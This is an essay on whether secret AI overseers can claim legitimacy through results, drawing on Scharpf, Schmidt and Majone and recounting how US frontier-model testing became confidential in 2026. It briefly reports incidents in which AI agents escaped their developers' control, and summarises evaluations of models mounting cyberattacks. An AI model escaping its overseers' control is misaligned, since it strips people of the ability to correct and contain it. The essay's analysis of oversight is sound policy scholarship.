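# Output legitimacy for confidential AI overseers whose successes the public cannot see

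## Legitimacy from consent, from procedure and from results

Political legitimacy is the right of a government or other public body to make decisions that people have reason to accept even when they dislike them. Political theorists usually trace that right to the people's consent, the quality of the procedure, or the results. A confidential AI overseer is a body that tests or restrains advanced AI systems and keeps most of its methods, findings or decisions from the public. The leading current case is in the United States, where the government tests the most capable ("frontier") AI models in secret under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Such a body has difficulty appealing to its results, because the main one is the absence of a catastrophe. The question is whether it can still earn the right to be obeyed, and how outsiders could tell.

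### Input, output and throughput

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two parts in a 1970 book. His *Governing in Europe* (1999) brought the distinction into the debate about the European Union, from which most later writers adopted it.

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) requires a legitimating argument to establish a moral duty to obey binding decisions that conflict with one's own preferences. It draws two such arguments from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Government "by the people" gives input legitimacy, the right to rule that comes from citizens' participation and consent, for example through elections and statutes. On this argument, people should obey because the rules are indirectly their own. Government "for the people" gives output legitimacy, the right to rule that comes from solving the public's problems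 effectively. Here people should obey because government can deal with problems that they cannot solve individually, through the market, or by voluntary cooperation.

An elected town council is a clear example of input legitimacy. If it doubles the price of street parking, a resident who voted for the losing side and thinks the charge is stupid still has a reason to pay it, because she had a vote and will have another. A central bank that holds inflation down relies on output legitimacy. Hardly anyone voted for its governors, and when they raise interest rates, some borrowers lose their homes. But the governors can point to stable prices, which no household can arrange for itself.

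Central banks draw legitimacy from consent as well as from results. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, points out that their independence generally rests on legislation that sets their purposes and means, and that a parliament could change this legislation if the bank stayed in conflict with what majorities want. The European Central Bank's mandate is harder to change because it is set by treaty. Anyone can also judge a central bank's governors by comparing the inflation rate with the target. A secret overseer may well have a statute behind it, but the public has no comparable figure by which to judge its results.

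Scharpf is stricter about output legitimacy than many who borrow the term, and warns that it is not the same as "output satisfaction". He reasons that arguments about legitimacy become relevant only when a policy hurts somebody's interests, so they must refer to structures and procedures that generally keep policy directed at the common interest, not to the merits of the disputed policy. On that reading, an institution's legitimacy comes from its make-up, and a good record is evidence about the institution. This matters for a secret body because the public may be able to read its founding rules even when all its findings are hidden.

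Steffek (2015), in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, also argues that output legitimacy requires results that serve the public interest, not just effectiveness. An overseer that was very good at sparing AI companies embarrassment would be effective, but it would have no claim on anyone's obedience. Steffek warns of technocratic paternalism, in which officials act on the interests they assume citizens have and never confront the interests that citizens voice. Secrecy can only make officials less likely to confront those voiced interests.

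Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, thought that input and output legitimacy left out the process in between. The terms come from systems theory, in which citizens' demands enter the political system and decisions come out. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) looked inside this "black box" and used the term throughput legitimacy for the right to rule that comes from the quality of the process. Michael Zürn and some other scholars, mostly in Germany and its neighbours, had already used the term. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge that quality by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Accountability means that officials explain what they did to a forum that can reward or punish them; transparency means access to information; inclusiveness and openness concern which groups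 outside government get a hearing. Schmidt and Wood base these criteria on legality, trust and fairness, where fairness means that officials apply the rules equally to everyone and that people can see them doing so.

A worker who loses her case at an employment tribunal may accept the ruling because of the procedure, even though she did not elect the judge and the result is bad for her. The judge heard both sides, applied a published rule and gave reasons, and she can appeal.

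Scholars disagree about how far one kind of legitimacy can make up for a lack of another. Anyone who defends a secret overseer has to take a side, because a body with little public consent or visible procedure would have to rely on its results. Schmidt and Wood, who hold that good process cannot make up for bad results, report that the literature often assumes that input and output can offset each other, and they cite Scharpf's 1999 book for this. But Scharpf wrote in 2003, about national democracies, that performance in one dimension could not fully substitute for deficits in another, so he is a shaky authority for the idea that results alone are enough.

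Scharpf (2013), in *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse*, written during the euro crisis, argues that the need for legitimation grows with the severity of the sacrifice and the political salience of the issue. By this standard, an overseer that only advises companies privately needs little justification. One that can keep a model off the market for a year needs much more, and so, arguably, does one whose silence millions of people take as a sign that they are safe.

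### Deserving trust and having it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy that people often conflate. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has that right. On their account, the right to rule gives people a "content-independent" reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, which holds whatever they think of the particular rule. For a secret overseer, this is the only kind of reason the public could have, because people cannot weigh the content of orders they never see.

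An overseer can have normative legitimacy without sociological legitimacy, or the reverse. In the first case, its testers might regularly catch dangerous flaws but be forbidden to tell anyone. The public, seeing only a closed building and a budget, would distrust an overseer that deserves acceptance. In the second case, the tests are worthless, but nobody happens to misuse a model for several years. The overseer publishes polished annual reports, ministers praise it, and the public feels safe. When an institution is open, the public tends to learn of its poor work eventually and sometimes learns of its good work, but secrecy makes both less likely.

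It is hard to find out what people believe. *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (Scharpf, 2007) notes that what people say they believe in surveys is only loosely connected to what they do, and that they may obey out of fear of penalties. It adds that the European Union hardly ever deals with its citizens directly, because national governments carry out its rules and face the public's anger. An AI overseer is in a similar position. It deals with a handful of companies, so ordinary people never get the chance to obey or defy it, and the companies' cooperation doesn't show what the public thinks.

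### What keeps the results out of sight

If results can justify a public body, at least in part, somebody has to judge those results against the alternatives. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution's legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits. Scharpf, writing about international agreements, says that reasonable voters can ask only that the outcome be better than it would have been without the agreement. Either test requires knowing what the body did, what followed, and what would have followed otherwise. Buchanan and Keohane, who had bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund in mind, call this the problem of factual knowledge and observe that some institutions make the facts impossible or far too difficult for outsiders to get. The problem is worse with a confidential AI overseer, and it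 has three separate causes.

One difficulty is that nobody, including the overseer's own staff, observes the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the overseer. Suppose the testers find that a model can write working attacks on the software that controls a power grid, and the company retrains the model before release. The staff know what the test found, but not whether anyone would have launched such an attack, whether it would have worked, or whether the company's own engineers would have caught the flaw a week later.

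Secrecy prevents the public from learning facts that insiders know, such as how many models they tested, how many failed, and what the companies changed afterwards.

An overseer's failures also take time to emerge. If its testers miss a dangerous capability, the mistake comes to light only after somebody has used the capability and caused harm. Until then, an overseer that has missed something looks the same as one that has missed nothing, even to its own staff.

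These causes are separate problems, though they tend to occur together and are easily mistaken for a single problem called "secrecy". An institution can have one without much of the others. A public vaccination agency, for example, publishes its doses, its costs and the number of measles cases, but it cannot identify the children who would have caught measles without the vaccine. It has the counterfactual problem and little of the others. Even that problem is mild, because measles is common enough for statisticians to compare places with high and low vaccination, whereas no such data exist for AI catastrophes.

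When a spy agency foils a known plot, its main problem is secrecy. Its officers have the names, the date and the explosives, so they have a fair idea of what they prevented, though the bomb might have failed anyway. The public doesn't know about it, because an announcement could expose an informant.

Failures can also appear late when an overseer's work and successes are both public. A building-standards office that approved asbestos in the mid-twentieth century could do all its work in the open. Anyone could see the cheap, fire-resistant buildings that its approvals made possible, but the diseases asbestos caused appeared decades later.

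A confidential AI overseer has all of these problems, to degrees that vary with the task. When it finds and removes a dangerous capability, its staff have fairly solid knowledge of the success but cannot share it, as with the foiled plot. Deterrence is more like vaccination without the statistics. If a company drops a risky project because it expects to fail the test, the overseer may never hear of it. The problems also make one another worse. A near miss is an event that could have led to a catastrophe but was stopped or happened to end well. Near misses would naturally give early warning that an overseer is failing, but secrecy hides them from the outsiders who might learn from them. The public may then see no successes for years and first learn of the overseer's work through its worst mistake.

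What helps with one of these obstacles can be useless against another:

| Obstacle | What could reduce it, in principle | What would leave it as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Missing counterfactual | Comparison with places or periods that had no overseer; trials in which outsiders plant known flaws in models and count how many the overseer finds | Publishing every file, since the answer is in none of them |
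| Secrecy | Publication, in part or after a delay; a cleared checker, meaning a person or body outside the overseer that may see its secrets and report on it to the public or to parliament | More testing, if the findings stay inside |
| Late failure | A search for mistakes before they do harm: retesting models that passed, collecting near misses, paying outsiders to find what the testers missed | A duty to report mistakes, where nobody has noticed any |

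Trials with planted flaws measure how often the overseer detects a danger, but they don't measure how many disasters those detections prevent.

Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. The buyer may fairly infer that the car is bad. They add that outsiders often find it easier to tell whether an institution is restricting information than whether it is doing its job, so the restriction can serve as a rough proxy for the failure. The comparison only partly fits an AI overseer, which has an honest reason to keep its tests from general view, because a published test can show attackers where to look and developers can train a model to pass it. But that reason does not obviously justify turning away an inspector who is bound to secrecy, and an overseer that did so would deserve suspicion. Even an inspector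 with full access can only report whether the overseer's safeguards work, not how much harm they will prevent, and may miss flaws that cause failures later.

### Three views of a secret overseer

Some hold that the overseer has the right to be obeyed if it prevents disasters and its downsides are acceptable, whether or not the public can see how it works. Others hold that only a public mandate and public rules can give it that right, so even an excellent record cannot justify a body whose powers citizens never granted and whose limits they cannot read. A third view is that checkers with security clearance can stand in for the public by examining the results and reporting whether the overseer deserves its power.

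## How US testing of frontier AI became secret in 2026

Before 2026, the US government tested AI models mostly out of public view but published some of its findings. Between June and November 2026, the Trump administration classified its test for the most capable models, withheld the unclassified rules of its new review, and nearly ended publication by its own testing centre. It did this by executive action, without a new statute. Some of the secrecy plausibly protects dangerous material, but much of it covers facts that would be of little use to an attacker, such as which companies take part and which officials make the decisions.

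### What the testing centre published before June

The centre started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is still part of NIST. It has never had the power to block a product. Companies give it models under voluntary agreements, often before release, and its staff measure what the models can do, such as how well they can break into computer systems.

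Some of the results reached the public. In its Biden-era form, the centre tested models with its British counterpart before their release and published the findings. Its later reports on named models mostly covered Chinese ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek trailed American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026 the centre tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that it was about eight months behind the leading American models.

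The centre said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In early June, the list of the centre's output on NIST's website had only a handful of reports on named models, alongside guidelines for testers and announcements of partnerships. If that list is roughly complete, the public saw the results of perhaps one evaluation in ten.

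That ratio may be defensible, since a company is unlikely to give an unreleased product to an office that publishes everything it finds. But nobody outside had a right to the results. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, notes that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The centre had published results out of habit and could easily stop.

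On 5 May the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which it would carry out "pre-deployment evaluations and other research" (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Within a week the Commerce Department's page about the agreements was gone. Visitors got an error message and later a redirect to the centre's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The deletion was a small sign of change, but it proves little by itself because web pages are also removed for routine reasons.

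### What section 3 of Executive Order 14409 does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government computers. Section 3, which sets up the review of frontier models, is less than a page long.

The order starts with a classified benchmarking process, which it assigns to the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and this one measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The three departments are also responsible for the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, makes that determination.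 The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and other officials. In effect, the NSA director decides which models are covered. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted.

The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't provide for telling anyone else. Outsiders therefore can't find out which models are above the threshold, or whether the NSA has moved it.

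The order also provides for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The government helps to choose them. News reports tend to describe the period, not quite accurately, as 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long everyone else must wait after the trusted partners get the model.

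The section ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The overseer is therefore weak on paper, because companies can decline its review. By Scharpf's standard, such a review needs little justification because it demands little sacrifice. But the statement covers only what "this section" authorises, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, and the administration used one of them ten days later.

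The order includes a routine clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Neither a company that thought the reviewers had treated it unfairly nor a citizen who thought they had been careless could sue under the order. In July, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, that it relies on existing funding, and that a voluntary review has gaps if a major developer stays out or the criteria are narrow.

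### Visible decisions and missing rules, June and July

About a week after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect, though the centre would keep testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause came amid growing worry that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

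The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the centre answered Gizmodo's questions. Later events mostly support the story. The one clear exception came on 23 July, when the centre and the British institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to make "open-weight", so that anyone could download and run it.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports detailed results. In one test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target, while the most capable American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In another test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3's safeguards did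 not stop it from trying, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full abilities, so the figures do not describe what an ordinary customer can do. The assessment still includes rather alarming results for American models, given as averages. It also shows that the two governments thought they could publish cyber scores without helping attackers. The public cannot learn from it how well the centre examines American models before release. An American administration can easily publish a finding that a Chinese rival lags behind, and if officials publish mainly such findings, the published record does not represent the centre's work well.

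Meanwhile the administration was making highly visible decisions. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls sensitive exports, sent a directive to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had unveiled days earlier, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group later filed in court. The complaint adds that the government had never used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but the main events match press reports.

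Two weeks later the administration let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The export controls on both Anthropic models ended on 30 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July.

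The voluntary framework did not exist yet, so companies were cooperating with a review that had no finished rules. They had also recently watched the government take a competitor's best products off the market. OpenAI may well have had good reasons of its own to agree, but under those circumstances it is hard to call its cooperation fully voluntary.

In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described the administration as deciding which companies could have the latest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official replied in the article that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. These statements could both be true, since picking a model's early users is not formally the same as approving its release. But the effect for the public is that the government shapes a release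 and no official answers for it, which fails Schmidt and Wood's test of accountability.

Outsiders learned of these decisions mainly because the companies could not hide them or chose to announce them. Anthropic could hardly withdraw two models in public use without saying why, and OpenAI had customers waiting. If the government persuades a company to drop or delay a model that nobody outside has heard of, the public will find out only if someone leaks it. The number of known interventions is therefore a minimum, and outsiders cannot tell how far it is below the true number.

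On 14 July the White House also launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the order had called for, where government and industry share information about software flaws and repair them. According to Protect Democracy, the only public document was a short press release that named no participating companies and gave no terms or legal basis.

### The framework that companies could read

The order had set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

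The next day, White House staff went through the document with industry. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. So the companies under review helped to shape the rules and know what is in them, while their smaller competitors, their customers, independent researchers and the public do not. This is a poor result by Schmidt and Wood's criterion of openness, because those consulted were a few of the firms with the most at stake.

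What the public knows of the contents comes from people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. It leaves out open models, which people can download and run for themselves.
- During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security storage, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
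- Various administration officials carry out the review, not a single office.

At the meeting, officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release instead of early versions. This lets testers examine something like the product people will use, but by then the company has spent most of the money and probably has a launch date in mind.

The lack of a single responsible office matters more for legitimacy than the storage arrangements do. If a dangerous model gets through, the public won't know whether to blame the NSA, the White House, one of several departments or the company. Even if the framework assigns responsibility precisely, the public cannot read the passage that does so.

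Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. National security is a good reason to hide test questions and perhaps the threshold, but it is hard to apply to a whole document that officials themselves treat as unclassified. The second reason is weaker, since tax guidance changes all the time and governments publish each version. The framework does seem to have been unsettled, though, because the same article reported that the administration was considering extending it to open models.

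The authorities also did not name the participants. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. By September businesses were eager to become trusted partners but could not tell how, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. Early access to a frontier model is worth a lot of money, and outsiders cannot check whether the government grants it on merit.

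### Protect Democracy's attempt to get the rules

On 7 August Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency wrongly withholds them.

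The group asked only for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted, the legal authority for the scheme, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to models. The complaint says the group was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds. The request is therefore a fair test of whether the government is protecting just its tests or the whole scheme, because an agency worried only about attackers could have released most of these records with redactions.

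Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to hurry, arguing that developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may bring another secret decision. On 17 August the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it lacked the staff and resources to search. The science office asked for the request to be sent another way. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not respond to the request for faster handling within the ten-day legal limit.

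On 1 September the group sued all four in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records by the end of the month, along with an index of everything they withheld and the legal ground for each omission. Even a bare index would have let the public see how many records the government considers too dangerous to release and how many it withholds for other reasons.

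The science office then released 132 pages. The group gave them to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who found almost all of the substance blacked out. He could make out very little except that Michael Kratsios, the head of the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

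Later in September the two sides agreed on producing documents. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office then wrote to the group, declining to produce key documents about the framework. The group's position resembles that of Buchanan and Keohane's used-car buyer, if he had stopped asking to inspect the car and would settle for seeing the terms of sale.

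A lawsuit can in principle still force the release of the documents, although redacting a page is not necessarily illegal. But freedom-of-information cases are slow, and Protect Democracy's point about timing seems right. By the time a judge rules, the reviewers may have reviewed several more generations of models and rewritten the rules they used.

### The centre's staff and the White House

The testing centre's director lost the job in April, within days of getting it, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In August, Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped. By 12 October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

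On that day Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the pair to help manage the centre, so the arrangement may predate the executive order.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, gives a similar account. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report also says the centre has stopped publishing its research. In June, the Journal's sources had described a pause while the government implemented the order, but by November the framework had been finished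 for three months and the centre had not resumed publishing its reports.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Neither side can point to a finding that the White House has changed, and because the reports are unpublished, neither would be likely to know of one.

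When asked about the centre, the White House said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers. The statement did not address the centre or explain what part, if any, the force has in testing. In September, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply with the pact.

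Cairncross has a role at almost every step. Under the order, he is among the officials the NSA director consults about the threshold. He reportedly helped to stop the centre's publications and began helping to manage it, and his office refused to produce the framework documents. An official who helps to run the tests and also controls what people learn about them is poorly placed to reassure anyone about the results. There is nothing sinister in one official having a large portfolio, though, and the administration could say that it has finally put someone in charge.

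### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar technical work more openly. It publishes reports on trends in what AI systems can do and results for some named models, but withholds other results. It says it never certifies a model as safe.

That refusal changes what the public can reasonably infer. Someone who reads a British result learns what the testers tried and what happened, but gets no official verdict. The White House also denies giving approvals. But when a model is released after weeks of government review, and officials have picked its first customers, many people will assume that it passed.

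The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so its access depends on companies' goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' latest systems. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. An overseer in this position can be fully open about its results and still have few to publish.

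For a person with no security clearance and no seat at the White House meetings, the view in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Body | Its rules | Its decisions | Its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, up to early June 2026 | Announcements of its agreements with companies | None to see, since it tested models and had no power over releases | A handful of reports, out of more than 40 evaluations it had completed |
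| CAISI (later CAISSI), since then | As before, with a new line to the White House known only from press reports | None announced | The July assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model; no regular reports |
| The agencies reviewing models under Executive Order 14409 | The order itself; the threshold is classified and the framework withheld | Only those that companies announce or insiders leak | None |
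| GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws | A short press release | No list of members or of the terms they accepted | A statement that it has begun to take in and rank flaws |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its stated policy of never certifying a model as safe | None to see, since it cannot block a release | Trend reports and results for some models; others withheld |

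## The case that good results can justify a secret overseer

Someone who accepts that the public can see very little of the US review may still think it legitimate because they believe good results are enough. Airline passengers fasten their seat belts when the pilot tells them to, without seeing the weather radar, and most would not want to vote on it. The best-known defence of unelected experts comes from Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist who wrote mainly about European regulators. Those regulators were not secret, so his argument has to be extended somewhat to cover a secret body.

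### Majone's defence of unelected experts

*The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) uses the term "non-majoritarian institutions" for bodies that carry out public functions but do not answer directly to voters or their representatives. Independent regulators are the main example. Majone asks why governments were giving these bodies more and more power.

Majone thinks the main reason for delegating policy to independent agencies is that elected politicians have trouble making credible promises. They hold office for a few years, so they gain little from a policy that would succeed only after the next election, and the next majority can undo whatever they adopt. An independent agency can hold to a policy for longer. He doubts that experts' greater knowledge is the whole explanation, since politicians write very detailed tax law and can hire consultants.

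He illustrates this with public utilities. A company that has built a waterworks cannot dig up the pipes and use them elsewhere, so politicians may be tempted to win votes by forcing its prices below cost. A company that expects this will not build. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from forcing prices so low that companies would not invest.

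That explains why governments delegate power. To explain why people should accept the result, Majone distinguishes efficiency from redistribution. A policy is efficient, or "Pareto-optimal", if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. While a society is still looking for such a policy, a good answer can benefit everyone, and Majone (2006) holds that deliberation matters at this stage. Experts can reasonably lead the search. But they have no special authority over who should pay for whose pension, and Majone leaves such choices to elected majorities.

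Preventing an AI catastrophe seems to fit this argument well. Nearly everyone loses if an AI-assisted attack shuts down the power grid, including the shareholders of the company that built the model. The benefits of prevention may come long after the minister who paid for the tests has left office. The problem of promises arises too, because a company that hands over an unreleased model is in much the same position as the owner of the waterworks. The model is very valuable, and the company will hesitate to share it if officials might leak it or use the review to favour a rival. An agency outside party politics could reassure the company.

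But the US reviewers are not outside party politics. The NSA director serves under the president, and officials at the testing centre reportedly answer to the White House. The United States therefore does not have the kind of overseer that Majone's argument supports. A defender could reply that voters chose the president, but that would justify the overseer by consent rather than by results.

*The choice of efficiencies and the necessity of politics*, which is aimed at classical liberals who want constitutions to shield markets from government, argues that there are many ways to promote efficiency and that a legislature has to keep choosing among them. There are also many ways to promote safety. An overseer could reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks by delaying every powerful model for six months, by letting only approved customers use the models, or by leaving the models alone and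 paying hospitals and water companies to repair their software. Each policy might prevent the same disaster, but a delay hurts developers and their customers, an approved list favours the firms on it, and repairs cost taxpayers money. People who agree about the goal can still have a political disagreement about which policy to choose, and technical skill won't settle it.

A legislature could make that choice and leave the testing to experts, so the objection narrows Majone's argument but does not defeat it. Majone also did not think good results were enough. He would address regulators' legitimacy problems by leaving them independent and strengthening the arrangements for holding them to account.

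### Why the work might have to be secret

A defender of a secret overseer also has to justify the secrecy. Published tests can show attackers where to look, and even knowing that an attack exists helps them, because people work longer on a problem once they know it has a solution. If the threshold for review were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it. These are good reasons to hide details, but the Kimi K3 assessment suggests that officials can safely publish summaries.

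Developers may also share more if it is kept confidential. Axios reported that the voluntary framework would set out the confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms that apply while the government has access to a model. The terms themselves needn't be secret, just as hospitals keep patients' records private but publish their privacy rules.

Warning people too early can also be dangerous. If a newspaper reports that a popular lock opens with a paper clip, burglars read it too, and locksmiths may not have a replacement yet. A warning that turns out to be exaggerated can cause needless panic.

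US officials have given a weaker defence than this. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports the White House's argument that national-security tests could contain classified information. That is a reason to withhold the tests, but not the unclassified framework. The White House has defended withholding the framework mainly with its remark about not broadcasting unclassified documents, which is hardly a reason.

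### The encryption episode

The best evidence that a secret overseer can do good work came to light in the first week of December 2026. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the fact that multiplying two very large prime numbers is simple, but no ordinary computer can recover them from the product in any useful time. Anyone who found a practical shortcut could read private messages or forge the signature a phone uses to check that a software update is genuine.

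*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the main account of what happened in private. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. All of this stayed secret for months.

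The public had some information during that time. A 28 July entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), describes weaknesses Claude had found in a quantum-resistant scheme and in cut-down versions of AES, a standard cipher. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. It had first shown the work to the government and to outside cryptographers, and the attack needed far too much computing power to be practical. People who followed the field therefore knew that AI was getting good at this kind of mathematics, but they did not know that the companies thought they might be able to break encryption already in use.

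On 2 December, three government agencies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and suggested larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change. Eight technology companies backed the guidance the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. But the NSA did not identify the algorithms at risk or the companies that had made the discoveries (Sabin 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

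Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of the missing details in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the government's announcement had referred to these. They had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

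Defenders of secret oversight can fairly claim much of this as a success. Companies in fierce competition told the government about dangerous findings, and officials understood the problem well enough to act. When the public heard about the findings, the warning came with instructions. VandeHei says it "seems like smart, proactive thinking".

The companies deserve part of the credit, though, because as far as outsiders know, they found and reported the weaknesses, not the NSA's own testers. The episode is therefore better evidence for a confidential channel between companies and government than for secret testing.

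It is also unclear what the months of silence achieved. Replacement encryption was already available, since the Commerce Department had been releasing post-quantum standards since 2024. Officials could have pressed for a faster switch in August without naming any algorithm, although a sudden push might have tipped off other governments. Waiting also carried risks. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, and that some equipment keeps its original encryption for its whole working life. An agency that bought such equipment in September may be unable to upgrade its encryption.

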